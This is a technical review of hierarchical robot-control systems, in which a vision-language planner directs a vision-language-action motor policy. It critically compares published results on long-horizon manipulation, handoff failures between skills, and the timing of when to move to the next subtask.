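Notes from earlier runs raised long-task success from 52.4% to 60.0%. To produce them, the system first attempted the same task ten times, and a VLM then summarized which commands the motor policy could carry out. This makes the comparison with the VLA alone less fair, because the VLA had no such practice. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the study gives the standard version's long-task score as 52.4% in most places but 58.2% in the test of memory length. If the higher figure is right, the notes added 1.8 points.

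### How far the results carry over

The best simulated system could not run in a real kitchen, because its scene descriptions and success detector rely on contact data from the simulator. Nothing in the simulated scenes moves unless the robot moves it, and the study treats delays as unimportant. A planner that reasons for several seconds before each command would be less attractive if a pan were heating on the stove. The layered versions also use more computing power, since they run a large VLM on top of the same motor policy.

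Hu and colleagues repeated the main comparison with different models, using Qwen3-VL as the planner and π0.5 as the motor policy on tasks adapted from LIBERO. π0.5 alone succeeded 43.3% of the time, the simple planner raised this to 70.0%, and the best design reached 83.8%. This result is useful because it doesn't depend on Google's models. But each task involves two objects in turn, both described indirectly, for example as "the drink you would pour over cereal". The tasks therefore favor a planner, which is good at both ordering steps and interpreting indirect descriptions. The paper reports 150 trials for each of three tasks, although its error bars are about what 150 trials in total would produce. With either number of trials, the gap between π0.5 alone and either layered version is well beyond chance.

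The team also tested a real ALOHA robot, which had to put fruit on plates of matching color. The VLA alone placed 3 of 15 fruits correctly, the simple planner placed 9, and the best design placed 12. On the real robot, the best design used only camera images, so the main objection to the simulated version does not apply.

The 15 fruits came from only five trials, and fruits in the same trial aren't independent. The difference between 3 and 12 is still unlikely to be chance, but the difference between 9 and 12 easily could be. Counting fruits also measures partial progress, so it doesn't show how many trials the robot completed. If each trial had three fruits, 12 correct placements could mean anywhere from two to four completed trials.

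### When the planner can look things up

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) compares three systems on eight longer tasks with real two-armed robots. In one, the VLA works alone but writes out its next step before moving, which makes it a stronger baseline than an ordinary VLA. The other two add a planner to the same VLA, either the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a VLM that Google trained to reason about physical scenes.

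The VLA alone reached progress scores of up to 44%. With ER 1.5 as the planner, scores were often near 80%, and on the more complex tasks they were nearly double those with Flash as the planner. The team alternated the systems on the same robots, so differences in lighting or hardware shouldn't have favored any of them.

The tasks suit a planner, though. Three of them, including packing the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, need a web search, which the planner can run as a tool. Two others require the robot to remember how objects were arranged and restore or swap them. The comparison shows that a planner with search and memory is useful, but it is weaker evidence on whether dividing up a task helps when the instruction and images already contain all the information.

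*Gemini Robotics 1.5* also breaks down the failures of the two layered systems:

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ended a subtask too early or late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA didn't complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans. This is compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that a more capable planner barely helped, because ER 1.5 differs from Flash mainly in its training for robots, and these tasks demand more of a planner than moving two objects across a table. The VLA's failures also fell slightly, perhaps because it received clearer instructions.

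### When the planner keeps a record

*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on longer tasks. A wheeled humanoid tidied a room, prepared ingredients, cooked them and made milk tea. Successful runs typically took 3 to 10 minutes. The same motor policy received either the whole instruction or a series of subtasks from a planner that kept a record of progress.

| Task | Steps | Policy alone | With planner |
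|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 25 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Prepare ingredients | 14 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cook tomato and egg | 22 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Make milk tea | 13 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All four | | 11 of 40 (27.5%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

With so few trials, the overall difference could still be due to chance. Four of the seven extra successes came from the cooking task, where the difficult step was adding salt. Salt hardly changes how the food looks, so policies that worked from the current images tended to add it repeatedly or not at all. The planner's record solved this, but a VLA with its own memory might have solved it too, so the result is clearer evidence for the value of memory than for a separate planner.

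On the milk tea task, the planner didn't raise the success rate, and average progress fell slightly, from 96.2% to 91.9%. Both versions got through most of the steps, then failed when fitting the lid or inserting the straw, and knowing which step comes next doesn't make those steps easier to carry out.

Cai and colleagues also use the planner to search over possible subtasks before committing to one. When the planner's confidence is low, it proposes several subtasks. A second model generates an image of how the scene would look after each one, and a third scores the results. The system keeps the most promising options and can extend them several subtasks ahead. A final model then chooses what the robot should do next.

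Across making milk tea, cleaning rooms and sorting books by height, search raised success from 16 to 23 of 30 trials. With book arrangements that weren't in the training data, the planner chose the right next step 74% of the time with search and 50% without it. Thirty trials are too few to be sure that search increases the number of completed tasks. But being able to search over subtasks is an advantage of using them, because a robot chooses subtasks far less often than individual movements and can spend more computing power on each choice.

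*Goal2Skill* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) combined memory with checks after each subtask and a diagnosis of any failure. On five simulated tasks from RMBench, a benchmark that requires memory, the system averaged 32.4% over 100 episodes per task, while the best end-to-end baselines averaged 9.8%.

That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the team copied the baselines' scores from the benchmark's paper and trained their own system on demonstrations divided into subtasks. Their tests of individual parts are more informative because every version uses the same underlying policy and training budget. Without the added parts, that policy averages 7.2% across the five tasks, so the gain is no smaller against this fairer baseline.

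On three tasks that depend heavily on memory, adding a history of events raised the average success rate from 6.7% to 27.7%, and the full system reached 35.3%. On the other two tasks, where the robot often has to correct a failed attempt, checking each subtask raised the average from 8.0% to 17.5%. Diagnosing the failures raised it to 24.0%, and the full system reached 28.0%.

The gains depended on the task. The system found the right order for a set of blocks 60% of the time, while no baseline exceeded 10%. On a task that required observing an object and then picking it up, it scored 8%, about the same as the best baseline.

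### When the planner shows the robot where to look

*HiVLA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a planner that sent a close-up image of the target object with each subtask. Across nine simulated tasks with 100 trials each, HiVLA's success rate averaged 83.3%, compared with 70.6% for the best baseline, H-RDT. H-RDT is an end-to-end policy that also supplied the starting weights for HiVLA's motor policy. The team fine-tuned all the systems on the same demonstrations, but HiVLA's planner also trained on 210,000 extra examples derived from them.

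One version of HiVLA kept the close-up image but replaced each subtask instruction with the instruction for the whole task, and it averaged 78.7% success. Giving the robot one subtask at a time therefore accounted for only about 5 points of HiVLA's 13-point gain over H-RDT. Nearly all of those 5 points came from the five harder tasks, where subtask instructions raised success from 64.4% to 73.2%. On the four easier tasks, which need only one skill each, the two versions scored 96.0% and 96.5%. Even with subtask instructions, HiVLA stacked three blocks successfully only 37% of the time.

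Yang and colleagues also tested how the planner's mistakes affect the system. When they corrupted 20% of the subtask instructions, success fell from 83.3% to 69.3%, and when they corrupted all of them it fell to 12.0%. Wrong target locations did less harm, and the system still succeeded 57.0% of the time when every location was wrong. The motor policy could often find the object from its other images, but it could not detect a mistaken instruction.

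On a real robot, HiVLA succeeded in 84 of 180 trials and H-RDT in 30. These trials involved pressing a bell or moving one object, so they are better evidence of how well the robot finds the right object than of how well it completes long tasks. When the robot had to pick one cup or block out of three, HiVLA succeeded in 13 of 60 trials and H-RDT in none.

*Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes LoHo-Manip, a system whose planner draws a suggested path for the gripper on the camera image and keeps a list of finished and remaining subtasks. The planner updates the list from each new image, so a failed subtask stays among the remaining ones.

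On VLABench, a simulated benchmark with five sets of 50 tasks, LoHo-Manip averaged 0.39 and π0.5 averaged 0.24. The largest gain was on indirect instructions, from 0.17 to 0.42. The score hardly changed on unfamiliar object categories (0.22 to 0.23). The same planner also helped a different motor policy, StarVLA, but by less, from 0.18 to 0.24. This is some evidence that one planner can work with several motor policies, although each needed fine-tuning to follow the drawn paths.

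In real-robot tests, LoHo-Manip handled new objects and new combinations of steps better than π0.5 after both were fine-tuned on the same 100 demonstrations. But LoHo-Manip's planner had also been trained on other robot recordings and planning questions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the split, the drawn path and the extra data.

### How equal were the comparisons?

*Beyond Flat Policies* reports the smallest gain. Its system, HiRoC, averaged 93.5% success on LIBERO with 50 episodes per task. OpenVLA averaged 76.5%, but a version that outputs action chunks, as HiRoC's motor policy does, averaged 91.0%. Reinforcement learning had also improved HiRoC's motor policy. Removing only the planner lowered success from 96.0% to 92.6% on tasks that mostly involve putting one item in a basket. These tasks require little planning, so the planner could help more on longer ones.

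HiRoC's reported 98.0% on LIBERO's long tasks may actually be its score on another set of tasks, called Goal. For several baselines, including OpenVLA, *Beyond Flat Policies* swaps the long-task and Goal scores given in the LoHo-Manip paper. If HiRoC's scores are also swapped, its result on long tasks is 84.4%.

The table below compares the systems with the baselines their teams used, and adds closer comparisons where they exist. Trial counts are per version.

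| Source and baseline | Trials | Baseline to layered | Equal data and computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, long tasks, same VLA alone | 1,000 | 25.3% to 40.6% (simple) or 67.1% (best) | Same VLA, but an added VLM. The best design also had simulator data and practice runs |
| Hu and colleagues, LIBERO, π0.5 alone | 150 per task | 43.3% to 70.0% (simple) or 83.8% (best) | Same VLA, but an added VLM |
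| *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, same VLA alone | 8 tasks, no trial count with the results | Up to 44% to often near 80% (progress) | Same VLA, but an added VLM with web search |
| Cai and colleagues, same policy alone | 40 | 27.5% to 45.0% | Same policy, but an added planner with its own training |
| Liu and colleagues, Goal2Skill, best published baseline | 500 | 9.8% to 32.4% | No, copied scores and different training |
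| Yang and colleagues, H-RDT | 900 | 70.6% to 83.3% | Same demonstrations, but an added planner with extra training |
| Yang and colleagues, hard tasks, HiVLA with the whole instruction | 500 | 64.4% to 73.2% | Nearly, since both versions use the planner's close-up images |
| Liu and colleagues, LoHo-Manip, π0.5 | 250 tasks | 0.24 to 0.39 | No, extra data for the planner |
| *Beyond Flat Policies*, HiRoC without its planner | 500 | 92.6% to 96.0% | Similar training, but an added planner |

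All of these averages favor the layered system. The pattern is fairly convincing because the studies use different robots, models and tasks. However, teams that build layered systems have a reason to publish favorable results. The gains are also smaller when fewer other things change between the systems compared. Giving HiVLA subtasks instead of the whole instruction added 9 points on hard tasks, and the simple planner in Google's simulator added 15.

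The VLA alone had less computing power than the layered system in every comparison. Extra size may not be enough to explain the gains, since doubling the size of a single VLM added only about a point in the TwinBrainVLA experiments. However, those tasks were short. A better test would compare the layered system with a VLA that has the same memory and success detector and a similar number of parameters.

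### From higher scores to dependable robots

A robot can improve a great deal in these tests and still need constant supervision. The humanoid in the τ0-VLA study averaged 87.9% progress with its planner but completed only 45% of its runs. On the room-cleaning task, it averaged 94.8% progress and completed half of its runs. If every failed run needed a person's help, a household that asked for ten such jobs a day would have to step in about five times.

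*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports failure rates that lead to a similar conclusion. If the 22% total is the share of subtasks that fail, as its label suggests, a robot would complete nine independent subtasks without a failure about 11% of the time. Progress near 80% is consistent with that.

Small trials also can't establish high reliability. Cai and colleagues ran each task ten times per system, and even ten successes in ten runs would be compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99% of the time, a team would need about 300 runs in a row without a failure. For a dish that takes ten minutes to cook, that is 50 hours of robot time, not counting cleaning up and resetting the kitchen.

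Someone deciding whether to use such a robot would want to know how long it works without help, how many times an hour a person has to step in, and whether performance declines over weeks as objects, lighting and equipment change. None of the studies in the table reports these figures or results from a working factory. The studies measure separate trials, usually with a reset in between. Companies may have such records from their own sites, but a fair comparison would also need records from an end-to-end system doing the same job in the same place.

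The type of failure matters too. In another of Cai and colleagues' tests, the VLA GR00T N1.7 drove the robot into the foot of a bed. In a success rate, that collision counts the same as failing to pick up a straw. A layered system with a success detector could stop the robot and call for help before a small mistake becomes a larger one, a possible advantage that success rates don't measure. None of the teams reports how often its system detected that it needed human help.

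Averages can also hide new failures. In CoachSI, constant instructions from a VLM made the robot fail many runs that it had completed alone. Each extra subtask also adds a handoff, where the robot may end one step in a position that makes the next one harder. If a household's robot already folds laundry reliably, an average over many tasks won't show whether adding a planner might put that at risk.

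## Where do layered systems themselves fail?

Splitting a robot's controller into a planner and a motor policy adds new ways for a task to fail. A skill may have to start from a position unlike any in its training data, or the system may move on before a step is finished. The motor policy may also misinterpret the planner's instruction, or keep following an old one while the planner computes the next.

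### Skills that work alone but not in sequence

Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, trained versions of π0.5 on nine household skills, such as moving to an object, picking it up and opening a door. They used demonstrations from BEHAVIOR-1K, the collection of simulated household tasks behind the BEHAVIOR Challenge. They then tested the same trained models in two ways:

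- From clean starts. The simulator restores a moment from a human demonstration, just before the skill begins. The robot is therefore in a good position, with the right objects in view.
- In sequence. A planning agent calls one skill after another, and each skill starts from whatever state the last one left.

In the sequence test, the robot runs a skill for 200 control steps, or about seven seconds. A VLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash) then receives images from the head and wrist cameras and a description of what the finished skill should look like. If the VLM outputs "yes" with a confidence above 0.6, the agent starts the next skill. Otherwise the robot continues until it reaches the skill's step limit, usually 800, and the agent tries again or changes the plan. The agent usually moves the robot back to the object before retrying.

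From clean starts, most of the skills worked well:

| Skill | Successes from a clean start |
|---|---|
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Place on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Pick up | 28 of 29 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |
| Place in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |

The paper's headline success rates of 77% to 100% exclude closing doors, which succeeded 67% of the time. Across all skills, the robot succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%).

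It did far worse when it had to perform skills in sequence. Over 30 runs on ten tasks, it completed 19.5% of the planned steps on average. In the round that Rui and colleagues analyzed in detail, 100 of 232 skill attempts succeeded (43%), although repeated tries at the same difficult step lower that figure. The robot completed one of the ten tasks, turning on a radio.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps doesn't account for this. The plans have between 4 and 26 steps. If every step succeeded 87% of the time and the robot stopped at its first failure, average progress would be about 45%. If every skill were only as reliable as moving to an object, average progress would still be about 29%. The robot in this test could also retry. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the person scoring progress gave no credit for valid plans that differed from the reference.

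Rui and colleagues sorted 130 failed attempts by cause:

| Cause | Failures | What typically happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 58 | The grasp didn't hold (31), a handle or switch didn't move (15), or the object ended up in the wrong place (12) |
| Finding the target | 37 | The target was out of view, or the robot went for the wrong one |
| Not ready for the next skill | 35 | The robot stopped too far away to reach the object |

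The causes come from the VLM's own explanations. Two of the researchers reviewed 21 of its failure verdicts and confirmed 20, but they didn't check whether the causes were right.

In the counter task, the robot can complete a subtask and still end up badly placed for the next one. Suppose it pulls the cupboard door open, and a success detector marks the step complete. The robot may now be standing behind the door, with the bag of rice hidden from its cameras and its gripper still turned sideways from pulling the handle. Demonstrations of "pick up the rice" mostly begin with the rice in view and the gripper pointing down, so a skill that works in nearly every test may fail here.

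A better check would cover two conditions:

φ(current skill) ∧ ρ(current skill, next skill)

Here φ is true if the current skill has met its goal, and ρ is true if the robot is ready to start the next one. For example, ρ would require an object to be within reach before the robot picks it up, and a door's handle to be within reach before the robot opens the door. Rui and colleagues have not tested the full version, but they tested one part of it by changing the check after each move from "the robot has reached the area" to "the object is within arm's reach" and keeping everything else the same.

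With the stricter check, the robot tried to move to an object 99 times instead of 74. It also completed the radio task, which it had failed before, but one extra success in ten could easily be chance. Control failures hardly changed, falling from 61 to 58. The check could detect that the robot was too far away, but the motor policy often used up its steps without getting close enough.

Some skills are unreliable even from clean starts, so handoffs don't explain every failure. In *Behavior-Skill*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) restored clean starting states for the skills in 50 BEHAVIOR tasks. π0.5 completed 48.4% of the skills and GR00T N1.7 completed 42.5%. Each model had to handle all 34 types of skill, including difficult ones such as pouring and closing lids. Rui and colleagues had trained separate versions of π0.5 for different groups of skills, which may partly explain their higher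 scores.

Even for a single skill, success rates vary a lot between tasks. In a smaller test with 12 tasks, π0.5 opened the door in 78% of attempts when cooking hot dogs but in 9% when making microwave popcorn. A success rate for "open a door" is therefore a poor guide to performance on a particular door. But Ma and colleagues also found large losses when skills were performed in sequence. When washing a baseball cap, π0.5 completed 80% of the skills from clean starts, yet its Q-score for the whole task was zero.

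### When one subtask constrains the next

A robot can complete a subtask in a way that makes a later one impossible. *Don't Drop the BATON* (Xu, Shang and Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of putting a can in a microwave. Gripping the can from above works well for picking it up, but the can and gripper together are then too tall for the microwave, so the robot has to grip the can from the side. If it has to carry the can and pour from it, a deep grip from above is better, because a can held only by the rim may fall. The same problem could arise with the soup and a low cupboard shelf, and the instruction "pick up the soup" wouldn't specify which grip the motor policy should use.

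The effect can be large. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which nine grasping policies all completed their first subtask about 95% of the time, but their success rates on the next subtask ranged from 0% to 78%.

Their system, BATON, puts a language model in charge of a VLA whose weights stay fixed. The language model writes programs that move the arm through free space, and calls the VLA only for parts that involve contact, such as pulling a handle. BATON adds three checks:

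- Before the VLA takes over, the wrist camera must show that the gripper is ready. To open a microwave, for example, the two fingers must be on either side of the handle.
- Between subtasks, the system undoes anything the last subtask left behind that would disturb the next, such as a gripper still turned sideways.
- Before starting a subtask, the system looks at the rest of the plan and chooses a method that later subtasks can build on. It keeps several methods for the same subtask, such as different ways to grip a can.

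BATON learns these methods by practicing each subtask separately. If a robot needs T attempts on average to get one subtask right, it needs about Tᴷ attempts to get K of them right in a single run, assuming it learns nothing from partial successes. Practicing them one at a time takes about KT attempts. For the eight subtasks of the counter task, with T = 3, that is 24 attempts instead of 6,561. The robot also has to practice any handoffs that fail, but there are at most seven.

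On RoboMemArena's simulated household tasks, which average over 1,000 control steps, BATON completed 63.5% of tasks and the best earlier method completed 46.1%. The paper's 37.7% improvement is relative, and the absolute difference is 17.4 percentage points. Harness VLA, a similar system without the three checks, completed 23.1%. It is the fairer comparison because it practices before the test, as BATON does, while the other methods are trained policies that don't. But Harness VLA practices whole tasks, so BATON's advantage over it could come from the checks, from practicing subtasks one at a time, or both.

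### Knowing when to move on

Google reports two measures of how well its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, follows a task on video. The first is progress classification, in which the model assigns each frame to one of five bands, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 picks the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The second is moment finding, in which the model identifies the frame where something important happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 is 91.3% accurate at this, and its answers are off by 0.96 seconds on average.

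The 57.4% doesn't measure how often subtasks end at the right time. If washing the front of a plate takes 30 seconds, the top band covers roughly the last six, so even a correct answer of "80–100%" doesn't mean the plate is clean. Some errors also matter more than others. Mistaking 20–40% for 40–60% wouldn't change when the robot moves on, but mistaking 40–60% for 80–100% might lead it to put a half-washed plate in the rack. The bands are more useful for detecting that progress has stopped than for deciding when a subtask is done.

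Moment finding is closer to what a robot needs in order to switch. An average error of 0.96 seconds is 48 commands on a robot that accepts 50 a second, or nearly one full action chunk from π0. That hardly matters after closing a door, but a robot pouring 50 milliliters a second would overfill or spill by about 50 milliliters if it stopped that late. The average doesn't show whether ER 2 tends to be early or late, or whether a few large misses account for most of the error.

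How sure a robot should be before it moves on depends on what each mistake costs. Let P be the probability that the step is done, C_early the cost of moving on too early, and C_late the cost of waiting when the step is already done. The robot should move on when P × C_late is greater than (1 − P) × C_early, which means

P > C_early / (C_early + C_late)

Suppose a robot that leaves a cupboard before the door is shut loses a minute coming back, while checking again takes three seconds. It should then wait until it is about 95% sure the door is shut. When it is filling a glass, waiting too long is worse than stopping early, so it should stop well before it is sure the glass is full. Rui and colleagues used a threshold of 0.6 for every skill. If the VLM's confidence is accurate, that threshold is right only where moving on too early is one and a half times as bad as waiting. For most household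 steps the ratio is probably higher, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that wrongly marking steps as complete did the greater harm. In *Enabling Long(er) Horizon Imitation for Manipulation Tasks by Modeling Subgoal Transitions*, Jain, Sachdeva and Paul (2025) also found that simple threshold rules for ending a subtask were brittle.

A single image may not contain enough information to decide when to move to the next subtask. If a robot has to uncover a block and then cover it again, the end of the first subtask looks just like the start of the second. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Orchestra. A language model splits the instruction into subtasks at the start. A small progress evaluator then runs alongside the motor policy and receives the same subtask, object locations and recent images. Each time the motor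 policy proposes an action chunk, the evaluator assigns the subtask's progress to one of 11 bands. If it picks the last band, Orchestra discards the chunk, finds the objects for the next subtask in the current images, and starts it.

The team compared the evaluator's decisions with the simulator's record of when each subtask was complete, using 500 cases per method:

| Method | Too early | On time | Wrong switch at the time limit |
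|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no "done" classifier | 1.2% | 55.4% | 43.4% |
| Progress evaluator, current image only | 12.8% | 77.0% | 10.2% |
| Progress evaluator, six recent images | 2.6% | 96.6% | 0.8% |

The yes-or-no classifier is the safest choice if early switches are the only concern, but it would leave a robot waiting on nearly half of its subtasks.

Orchestra also improved performance on whole sequences. Wen and colleagues built a simulated test with tasks of 6 to 18 subtasks each. π0.5 completed an average of 0.93 consecutive subtasks when it received the whole instruction, and 3.60 with Orchestra. The average rose to 7.35 when the motor policy also received recent images and the locations of the relevant objects.

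Here the handoffs themselves seem to have lowered performance only a little. π0.5 succeeded at 85.0% of isolated subtasks, and the improved policy at 95.2%. If those rates held throughout a sequence, the policies would average about 4.7 and 8.6 consecutive subtasks, not far above the actual 3.60 and 7.35. The BEHAVIOR robot's performance fell much more, perhaps because it also had to move around a house and could end up in a bad position in many more ways.

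### Instructions that the motor policy misreads

Even when a planner issues the right instruction, the VLA can fail to follow it. *LIBERO-CF*, a benchmark introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), tests this by placing a VLA in a familiar scene and giving it a different task from the one it learned there. Current VLAs often carry out the learned task anyway. The paper proposes also running a second version of the policy without the instruction, then amplifying the difference between the two predicted movements. This needs no new demonstrations and leaves the VLA's weights unchanged.

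Layered systems fail partly because developers usually train the planner and the motor policy separately, so nothing in training keeps the planner's instructions consistent with the robot's movements. In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to score how well an instruction matches a movement. Their system generates several instruction-movement pairs for the same scene. They then train the planner to favor the instruction from the best-scoring pair over the one from the worst.

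The extra training made almost no difference to the movements. On recordings of a robot arm pushing blocks around a table, the mean squared error was 0.046 before it and 0.045 after. Even with human-written instructions, the error was 0.043. The motor policy may therefore have made little use of the instructions, in which case improving the planner could not have helped much. The direction of its predicted movements also bore little relation to that of the demonstrated ones, with an average cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero in every version. Wulff and colleagues identify a real gap in how these systems are trained, but they report no success rates for a robot, so their experiment is a poor test of whether their method closes it.

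### While the planner thinks

Motor policies have no reliable way to stop when a subtask is done. Suppose the robot has just put a plate in the rack and the planner needs two seconds to choose the next step. A policy that starts a new action chunk every half second will begin four more chunks under the old instruction, and it might take the plate out again.

Standing still would avoid this, but pauses can disrupt tasks that need continuous movement, as *VLALagBench* (2026) points out for delays within the motor policy. The planner in *Libra-VLA* (2026) produces rough plans for M action chunks at once and queues them, so the motor policy doesn't have to wait for it during the next M − 1 chunks. But the last plan in the queue is M − 1 chunks old by the time the robot uses it. With half-second chunks and M = 4, that plan could be 1.5 seconds old.

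Another answer is to call the planner only when something has changed. Yi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Critic in the Loop*, add a third component, a "critic", to a brain and cerebellum built from π0.5. The critic is a small VLM with about 0.2 billion parameters, and it checks the camera images about 20 times a second while the robot moves. It estimates progress as

V = max(−1, (t − L) / L_max)

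where t is the time since the subtask began, L is how long the subtask took in that training run, and L_max is a typical upper limit for that subtask. V rises toward 0 as the subtask nears completion. The critic can also output a special marker for an accident, such as a dropped object.

The planner runs again when V is close to 0, when the critic reports an accident, or when V has not reached a new high for 180 frames, or about nine seconds. In the last case, the arm first returns to its starting position. Each time, the system discards any remaining commands from the old action chunk so the robot doesn't keep carrying out a finished instruction.

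The team ran ten trials of each test on a real two-armed robot:

| Test | π0.5 alone | With planner | With planner and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack tableware laid out in order | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Stack tableware in mixed order | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Cup on an unfamiliar side | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Cup knocked over during the task | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Put rubbish from a desk in a bag | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total out of 50 | 10 | 19 | 37 |

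The gain from 19 to 37 is too large to be chance, but it can't all be attributed to the critic. The version without the critic chose a new subtask for every action chunk, so it was slow and switched back and forth between subtasks. It also lacked the critic version's short-term memory and its rule for returning the arm to the start. That rule seems to have helped a lot with the cup on the unfamiliar side. The right arm kept reaching for a cup it couldn't grasp, and moving that arm out of the way let the robot try with its left. A planner with an ordinary eight-second timer and the same rule might have produced much of the same gain.

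### Better planner or better motor policy?

Yi and colleagues ran another test with the unfamiliar cup that separates planning failures from motor failures. When the training data contained no examples of the left arm moving bowls, the robot failed all ten trials, and no instruction from the planner could make up for the missing examples. With those examples, it succeeded in seven. When the planner also had to name which arm to use, the robot succeeded in only three, because the planner often named the wrong one. When the researchers supplied the correct arm, the robot succeeded in nine. A better planner would therefore have helped, but only after the motor policy had learned to use the left arm.

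In Orchestra, the motor policy was the main limit. Replacing the progress evaluator with perfect information from the simulator raised the average only from 7.350 to 7.374 consecutive subtasks completed, and using a different language model as the planner lowered it to 7.19. Taking recent images away from the motor policy cut the average to 3.76. The planner was still essential, since removing it left an average of 1.50 even after the team retrained the policy on long instructions. Wen and colleagues reviewed 65 failures on a real robot and attributed 57 to the movements, 4 to progress estimates, 3 to locating objects and 1 to the plan.

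On RoboMME, by contrast, perfect subgoals more than doubled the success rate, but its tasks are hard to remember and fairly easy to carry out, so the two findings are compatible. Which part to improve depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | What a better planner or checker could do | What the motor policy would need |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction names the wrong object or arm | Fix it | Nothing |
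| The system moves on too early or too late | Fix it | Nothing |
| The grip makes a later step impossible | Choose a different grip | The ability to use that grip |
| The motor policy ignores the instruction | Try simpler wording or point to the target | Training in which the instruction matters |
| The robot is in an unfamiliar position | Notice, and send it back | Practice from such positions |
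| The grasp slips | Ask for another attempt | More reliable grasping |

More demonstrations of the usual kind may not be enough to prepare skills for unfamiliar positions. Rui and colleagues suspect that these demonstrations would mostly add examples from clean starts, where the skills already work, and recommend training on the states that earlier skills leave behind. An earlier experiment cited by Xu and colleagues supports this. Changes in how the scene looked at the start of a subtask cut the success of four policies by 34% to 67%, and training on thirty times as many demonstrations did not remove the drop.

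## Can one model do both jobs, or can a planner do without a VLA?

Most of the comparisons so far are between a VLA alone and a VLA with a separate planner. Engineers can also have one model choose a subtask and then produce the movements for it, or have a planner call ready-made motor skills without a VLA. Results from these designs suggest that explicit subtasks help most on unfamiliar tasks, and that a robot needs something faster than a large VLM to control its movements. There is much less evidence that the planner has to be a separate model.

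### One model, two outputs

π0.5 writes its own subtasks and then generates the movements for them with the same weights. In the notation for layered systems, Black and colleagues divide the job like this:

π(a, ℓ | o, g) = π(a | o, ℓ) π(ℓ | o, g)

Here g is again the overall goal and ℓ the subtask. Apart from memory, which π0.5 lacks, this is the same arrangement as a planner above a motor policy, and the formula allows one model to be both parts. The movement depends on the goal only through the subtask, so a wrong subtask can lead to wrong movements in π0.5 just as it would with a separate motor policy. π0.5 also writes subtasks less often than it generates movements. It uses four cameras to choose a subtask and three to carry it out.

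The model learned to write subtasks partly from robot recordings that people had labeled step by step. People also guided a trained robot through chores one instruction at a time, which produced examples of good subtask choices, much as remote control produces examples of good movements.

Black and colleagues tested how much the written subtask helps by changing what chose the subtasks while keeping π0.5's way of producing movements the same. The tasks were putting dishes in a sink, putting an item in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed, in rooms that weren't in the robot's training data. Each version normally had ten runs per task, scored by progress.

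The full model did best, ahead of even a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. The second-best model was trained on subtask labels, but at run time it received only the overall instruction and wrote no subtasks. Removing the labels from training as well made performance significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from learning about subtasks during training, and writing them out at run time added less.

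GPT-4 did worst as the planner, even with a description of the task and a list of common subtasks to choose from. This is weak evidence against separate planners, because GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had no training on robot data. The human expert's result is more interesting, because a person should know that the dishes go in the sink. If the gap isn't chance, π0.5 may be better than the expert at choosing wording and timing that suit its own movements. A separate planner would have to learn what suits its motor policy, as the planner in the Google DeepMind study did from notes on earlier runs.

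The tasks were also fairly short, with three scored steps for the laundry and four for the drawer, so the experiment can't show how much written subtasks would help with the eight-subtask counter task. π0.5 also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. Writing down the next step doesn't help much if the model can't track which steps it has done.

### Changing the inputs instead of the model

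A single model can also treat different parts of a subtask differently. To make handoffs more reliable while keeping a single policy that trains on all the data, *Long-VLA* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) splits each subtask into a moving phase, when the arm approaches an object, and an interaction phase, when it handles the object.

Long-VLA uses a fixed camera while the arm is moving and a gripper-mounted camera while the arm is handling an object. The fixed camera shows where the target is, but after several subtasks its view may look unlike the training data, while the gripper camera's close-up view changes less.

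The switch happens inside the network. Each input has a value m, which is 1 if the current phase uses that input and 0 if it doesn't. An active input i then gives input j the weight

Aᵢⱼ = mⱼ exp(Pᵢⱼ) / Σₖ mₖ exp(Pᵢₖ)

where Pᵢⱼ measures how relevant j is to i. Setting m to 0 for the gripper camera gives its images no weight, without changing the rest of the model. The model outputs the phase as an extra number with each movement, so it needs no separate program to decide when to switch.

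Fan and colleagues first tried a new policy for the moving phase and an existing one for the interaction phase. On CALVIN, this raised the share of runs that completed at least three subtasks in a row from 71.9% to 87.5%, but the share that completed all five fell from 51.1% to 34.2%. Fan and colleagues call the overall result a clear improvement, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in runs that completed all five. Using two models seems to have helped early in the sequence and hurt later.

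The single model did better on longer sequences. Fan and colleagues extended CALVIN to ten subtasks and compared Long-VLA with the policy they had built it from:

| Test | Base policy | Long-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ten simulated subtasks, less training data | 11% | 20% |
| Ten simulated subtasks, more training data | 45% | 56% |
| Four-step kitchen cleaning with a real robot | 8 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

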